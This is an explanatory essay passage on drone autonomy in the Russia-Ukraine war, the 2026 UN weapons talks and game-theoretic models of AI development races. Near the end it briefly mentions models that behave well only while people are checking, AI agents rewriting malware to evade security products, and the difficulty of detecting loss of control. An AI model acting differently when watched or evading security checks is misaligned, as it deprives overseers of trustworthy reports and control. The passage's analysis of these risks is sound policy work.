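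Outsiders know Russian policy mainly from its diplomacy. Russia has said for years at UN talks that people should keep control over such weapons, but that each state should decide how and that the existing laws of war are enough. No Russian rule like the Ukrainian ban seems to be public, and the Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia suggest that any such rule allows tests on a city.

McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside" human judgement about proportionate force and civilian safety. "Completely" goes beyond the evidence so far, since operators on both sides still choose most targets. But her concern that technology is developing faster than the rules in both countries fits Ukraine, where most of the rules come from one ministry instruction.

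### Could software choose better than people?

Some people think removing the operator could save civilians. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that a machine doesn't panic, seek revenge or need to shoot first to protect itself, and so might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers. The United States made a related case to the UN experts in 2018, listing ways autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians.

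A human decision to attack protects civilians only when the person making it wants to protect them. In 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators had hunted civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region and that the killings were crimes against humanity. Those operators chose their victims while watching live video.

Software would not necessarily have spared anyone in Kherson, because the same army would have written its target list. The Russian freelancers who used Claude to develop a drone swarm included "person" among the swarm's target categories. An army that does try to obey the law would need to know whether a program makes fewer wrong attacks than a pilot in the same place under the same jamming, but neither side has published such a comparison. Software already helps by keeping a drone on the vehicle that a pilot picked, but the pilot still chooses the target.

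The ICRC doubts that armies could use autonomous weapons against people without a serious risk of breaking the law, because soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender. The software would have to recognise surrender in aerial footage shot in poor light, and the soldiers would have no reason to know which gesture it was programmed to detect.

### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026 its expert group agreed on elements for a possible agreement. The group described such a weapon as one that can identify, select and lethally engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

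According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a drone sent to attack a category of targets still falls within the description, whereas a "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers picked themselves, such as a particular formation. If the Ukrainian investigators are right about the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Russian operators chose the station and the software chose the tank. Russia could argue that the station was a specific group of targets its personnel had picked, which would put the drone outside the description.

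In the same session Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said it would review weapons according to its own obligations. It also said the text should not require constant direct human control. The day before, the chair had removed a paragraph that Austria and Brazil wanted to keep, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He said that some delegations would not accept the word "shall", and that "should" might weaken states' existing duties. An earlier draft had asked states not to manufacture autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully.

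In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the result of the talks incomplete but sufficient to start negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that, by the November review conference, supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that support produced so little. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Over the week, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol shrank to one for "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and the text no longer included them by 3:30 a.m.

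The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will not decide whether it is legally binding until the drafting ends. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Three days later, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

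At the pace the Ukrainian researchers estimated, Russia could modify its Gerans eight to twelve times in the two years before the experts finish. Rules about particular technologies would probably be out of date by then, which favours rules about results, such as what a weapon may attack and how long it may search.

Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to look outside the CCW. Governments did that for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after CCW talks stalled. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states have since left the mine ban, citing the threat from Russia.

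## What carries over to the race in advanced AI

AI companies and the governments that back them also have to choose between testing for longer and moving sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of that choice. The model assumes that the first AI of a new and very powerful kind would be so valuable that every team would badly want to finish first.

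### A race in which only the winner's safety counts

Each of *n* teams has a skill level *c*, a random number between 0 and µ. Each team also picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

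Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader took every precaution, the other team could win by setting its safety just below 0.7. That would be worth almost 0.7 to it, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader succeed, so it would cut its precautions. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety to 0.6. The other team could then win only with safety below 0.3, which is worth less to it than the 0.3 it expects from letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5). The leader builds the AI, with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

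The leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 0.5 and the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles from 40 to 80 percent, even though the leader is as skilled as before.

Teams' skill levels are random, so the chance of disaster is an average over every possible combination of them. The table gives that average for a few cases, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. When µ is high, skill matters a lot and a team gains little by cutting corners.

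| Case | Nobody knows any team's skill, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters less (µ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Less enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safer when skill matters more and when the teams dislike each other less. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams take safety risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

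Information raises the risk in every row. In the first row, a team that knows nothing has no reason to gamble, so both teams take every precaution. Once they learn more, a weak team may find out that it will probably lose unless it gambles, or a leader may find out that its rival is right behind. Other teams get good news, but they were already as safe as they could be, so they can't offset the extra gambling. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that teams don't know their own skill was close to the truth, since researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

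Later work is more favourable to public information about capabilities. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing for a dangerous military technology. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed, and one that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. In the model, states are safer when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except in a very decisive race, where even a small lead is likely to bring victory.

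The first nuclear bomb shows the danger of overestimating a rival. Many of the physicists who built it feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work continued, and Joseph Rotblat was almost the only scientist to leave for that reason. The correction came too late to change much, because by then the project had other reasons to continue.

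Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster for everyone to a rival's win. A government fighting for its country's survival might come close to that preference, but a company afraid of losing customers shouldn't, so the model probably fits AI developers better than it fits Russia and Ukraine.

### Safer technology and bolder rivals

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that may use a risky technology before learning how to limit its dangers. In the model, if states are holding back from the riskiest technology, making it safer can lead them to use it, and the extra use can cancel or outweigh the gain in safety.

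Suppose commanders use the recognition program from the earlier examples, which wrongly marks one civilian vehicle in 100, only on a road near the front. If 1% of the vehicles there are civilian, it wrongly marks one vehicle for every 10,000 that pass. Engineers then make the program ten times more accurate, and the commanders decide it is good enough for a city, where 99% of vehicles are civilian. It now wrongly marks about ten vehicles for every 10,000 that pass, so it does about ten times as much harm as before. If the engineers had made it a thousand times more accurate, it would have done less harm in the city than the original program did on the road.

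An AI company could make the same mistake by adding a monitor that catches most of a model's errors and then letting the model work unsupervised. Safety research can still help. If the company was going to leave the model unsupervised anyway, adding the monitor makes that safer.

The model also implies that closing the gap between rivals can either raise or lower the danger. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is only a little behind may gamble because it could win by cutting corners, so the shared risk falls if that state catches up.

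Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that he worries the Chinese military might take more risks with untested AI because it feels behind the United States. But the Chinese officers he had talked to were sceptical of AI and wanted people to keep control of it, so his worry is about what they might do under pressure from above.

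### What shorter cycles change

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race with one finish line. Russia and Ukraine have been adapting for almost five years without reaching one, and many of their leads have lasted only weeks or months. A short lead is worth less than a long one, so people have less reason to take risks for it, but they also have to decide more often whether to take risks.

Suppose a developer gains 1 unit for each month it is ahead and would lose 1,000 units in a disaster. A 24-month lead is then worth 24 units, so the developer would accept up to a 2.4 percent chance of disaster to get it. The figures in the table are for a developer that always takes the largest risk worth taking.

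| How long a lead lasts | Value of one lead | Risk accepted each time | Choices in ten years | Chance of disaster in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 | 2.4% | 5 | 11% |
| 3 months | 3 | 0.3% | 40 | 11% |

The effects cancel almost exactly, because ten years of being ahead is worth the same whether it comes in one stretch or several. We can therefore infer little about how dangerous a race is from cycle length alone, and the outcome depends on details that the example leaves out.

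The effect of shorter leads depends on how well the developer can judge small risks. If rushing a release adds a 1 percent chance of disaster, the developer's expected loss is 10 units. That loss is worth accepting for a 24-month lead but not for a three-month lead, so a developer who knows the risk is more careful when leads are short. A developer who wrongly thinks that rushing is harmless will do it every time, and the chance of disaster would reach 5 percent after five rushed releases and 33 percent after 40. Short cycles make this mistake more likely because they leave less time for the tests that would reveal the risk.

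Leads in AI may not fade as front-line leads do when the enemy finds a countermeasure or copies the idea. Scharre described a gap of six to 12 months between the leading American and Chinese laboratories, which looks like a series of short leads. But if AI does more and more of the research that produces its successors, a lead might grow by itself, and a few months could matter far more than they seem to. Trager and his co-authors found that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Developers will act on what they expect the next lead to bring, so a single company that believes a lead will be decisive could start a race that the others consider pointless.

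Frequent rounds can also make restraint easier to sustain. Dasdan gives an exact condition under which rivals can sustain an agreement through a threat, with each holding back only as long as the others do. Suppose two companies agree on a minimum testing period. If one cheats, it gains 2 units a month until its rival notices, then loses 36 when the agreement collapses. If the rival notices after three months, the cheater gains 6 and loses 36. If the rival takes two years to notice, the cheater gains 48, which is more than it loses.

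It is much harder to notice what a rival has done in AI than in the drone war, because a new Geran antenna turns up in the wreckage while a skipped test leaves nothing to find. Dasdan compared AI with successful arms control agreements, such as those on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and judged the conditions worse for AI on most of eight points.

### How lessons from the war travel

The war also affects the AI race more directly, because other countries are learning from it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that wars in which great powers don't fight each other directly probably speed up military AI competition, by showing what works and spreading it. Whether that makes a war between great powers more likely depends partly on whether the new technology favours attack or defence.

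Ryan's study for SCSP gives the fullest account of the copying, and describes Russia, Iran, North Korea and China as a bloc that shares lessons without a formal alliance. North Korea is the clearest case. When its soldiers joined the fighting in Kursk in late 2024, they attacked in large formations, mostly without drones or artillery, and suffered heavy losses. By February 2025 they had changed their formations, learned to avoid and destroy drones, and begun using their own drones with artillery. Russia also gave North Korea what it needed to build Russia's version of the Shahed, and thousands of North Korean workers went to Russian drone factories.

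Iran had less success. In April 2024 it attacked Israel with 170 drones, 120 ballistic missiles and 30 cruise missiles, sending the drones first to draw out the defences, much as Russia had done in Ukraine. Israel and its allies stopped most of them. A method that works against one country's defences may do badly against another's, so members of the bloc can pass on a method quickly without getting the same results.

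China matters most to the AI race. Ryan cites American researchers who found that almost every Chinese university, think tank and military research institute was studying the war. Chinese military writers concluded that escalation between great powers is hard to control, that foreign aid greatly affected the course of the war, and that armed forces need many more uncrewed systems. Some think a long war would wear away America's technological advantage, because factories and a willingness to accept casualties would matter more. More than 3,000 Chinese manufacturers now make counter-drone equipment or parts for it.

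China's access to Russian experience has limits. China has not sent troops, and its hackers have allegedly broken into Russian military databases to learn more about the war, which suggests that Russia doesn't share everything. Ryan also cites Joel Wuthnow, an American specialist on the Chinese military, who cautions that these lessons could change China's doctrine or forces without affecting its decision to go to war.

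Little of this concerns frontier models. The nearest thing to a Chinese lesson about AI is a theory called "dissipative warfare", which Wang Ronghui set out in the military newspaper *PLA Daily* in 2023 and 2025. It calls for a fast loop of sensing, deciding and acting that throws an enemy's military, political and economic systems into disorder. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, reads it as a plan to exploit the time that Western forces spend on human review and certification, but acknowledges that Chinese institutions are opaque and that he is inferring how they work from outside. A theory in a newspaper doesn't show that China has a working system, but a Western planner who assumes it does might cut those reviews. Trager and his co-authors warned about this kind of overestimation.

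Foreign companies are learning in Ukraine too. Since July 2025 the "Test in Ukraine" scheme has invited them to try their systems in combat. Ruzic reports that Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, wanted to cut procurement from six years to two. Ukraine's library of labelled battlefield pictures, which Britain can now use, could spread Ukraine's experience further. But those pictures are used to train programs to recognise tanks and drones, and would add little to a general-purpose model.

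Kempkey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about criminals, finding that conflict zones have so far passed on "human skill, not AI knowledge". Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the attacks were rising before those reports.

The war probably influences frontier AI mainly as an argument for speed. Hegseth's AI strategy, whose slogan is "speed wins", covers language models as well as drones. Ruzic wants the Pentagon to judge programmes partly by how quickly they can field a change. Responsible Statecraft's opinion piece *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* accuses technology companies of using fear of China to avoid safety rules. That motive is hard to prove, and an executive can want fewer rules and also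 be genuinely afraid of China.

The argument is much weaker for language models than for radios that the enemy can jam. Ruzic himself warns that Ukraine's system can't be copied in peacetime, because it depends on a threat to the country's existence. Competition also doesn't have to make people less cautious. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that American nuclear researchers devised the first frameworks for analysing technological risk while trying to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

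### Is it an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre objects to calling competition in AI an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires rivals to raise their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year and growth in an arms race above 10 percent. The Pentagon's AI research cost about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre also points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that most of the money comes from private companies that aren't building weapons.

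The figure is old, and Scharre was still using a similar estimate, about 1 percent, when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in late 2025. It also measures the size of AI spending, not its growth. Even so, spending that small can't be raising the whole military budget by 10 percent a year. The Pentagon's request for 300,000 drones and Russia's planned spending on jet drones look more like an arms race, but mainly in aircraft.

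He prefers to call it a competition in adoption. He argues that a one-year lead in the laboratory means nothing if the American military uses AI that is five or ten years behind the best available. Hegseth's order to make new models available within 30 days is an attempt to close that gap. Some weapon developers have no such gap. Russian freelancers, for example, wrote drone software with the same Claude models that civilian programmers use.

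Scharre worries that the competition will make militaries skip tests. His best example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. The programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and in April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the pressure came from the schedule, and the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Some corner-cutting that looks like the result of a race may therefore have a more ordinary cause, and would then continue even if the rival disappeared.

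A slow bureaucracy does not prevent rushed production. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from initial idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

Scharre advises governments not to talk of an "AI arms race", because a rival who believes there is one may cut its own testing. That advice is hard to follow when companies are also competing. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking comes closer. Responsible Statecraft notes that most AI breakthroughs come from industry, unlike those in earlier arms races. Defence budgets could stay flat while that race got faster, so finding no arms race by Wallace's test would not show that anyone is being careful.

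### Where the comparison fails

Because an FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars, Ukraine could lose thousands a month and keep improving them by learning from each loss. An AI company trains only a few frontier models a year, at enormous expense, so it has far fewer chances to learn from failure before its next decision.

Drone failures are also mostly local. A bad software update affects the units that installed it, while others can keep using the old version. But thousands of organisations use the same popular AI model, so one fault can harm all of them in the same week. Staged releases reduce this danger, but a fault that appears only once in millions of uses may still get through.

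In war, the enemy provides much of the feedback. Ukrainian crews learned within minutes that a radio was weak because Russian forces jammed it. No one exposes a frontier model's flaws this way. Users quickly notice wrong answers and crashes, and companies can fix them. Users may not notice when a model leaves subtle security holes in the code it writes, or behaves well only while people are checking. Kempkey and colleagues, who call this part of their work speculative, expect loss of control over an AI system to be difficult to detect, trace to its cause and stop, especially in a war where many AI systems and people act at once.

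An AI company can sometimes undo a mistake faster than an army can. It can switch off a model within hours if the model runs on its own computers, while an army needs months to replace a radio across the front. But the company can't recall a model that other people have downloaded, or undo what a model has already done. How much of a failure it can reverse depends heavily on how it released the model, which it decides before it knows about the failure.

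Delay also does less harm in most of the AI race than in war, because a company's older model keeps working after a rival releases a new one. The strongest wartime reason for skipping tests therefore mostly doesn't apply to commercial AI.

Computer security is the main exception. Copying a program is free, attackers find out quickly whether an attack worked, and a defender's update can stop that attack. When the Conficker worm spread across the internet in 2008, the task force fighting it faced one new version after another, all written by people. AI agents have since begun rewriting malicious programs to get past security products, and Scharre fears malware that adapts by itself.

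He also thinks this contest could favor the less careful side. Attackers may not mind if an unpredictable program does unexpected damage, while defenders have to worry that an AI guard will lock their own staff out of the network. Defenders could gain more from AI if they used it to find and fix flaws before attackers found them, but many are slow to install even the fixes they already have.
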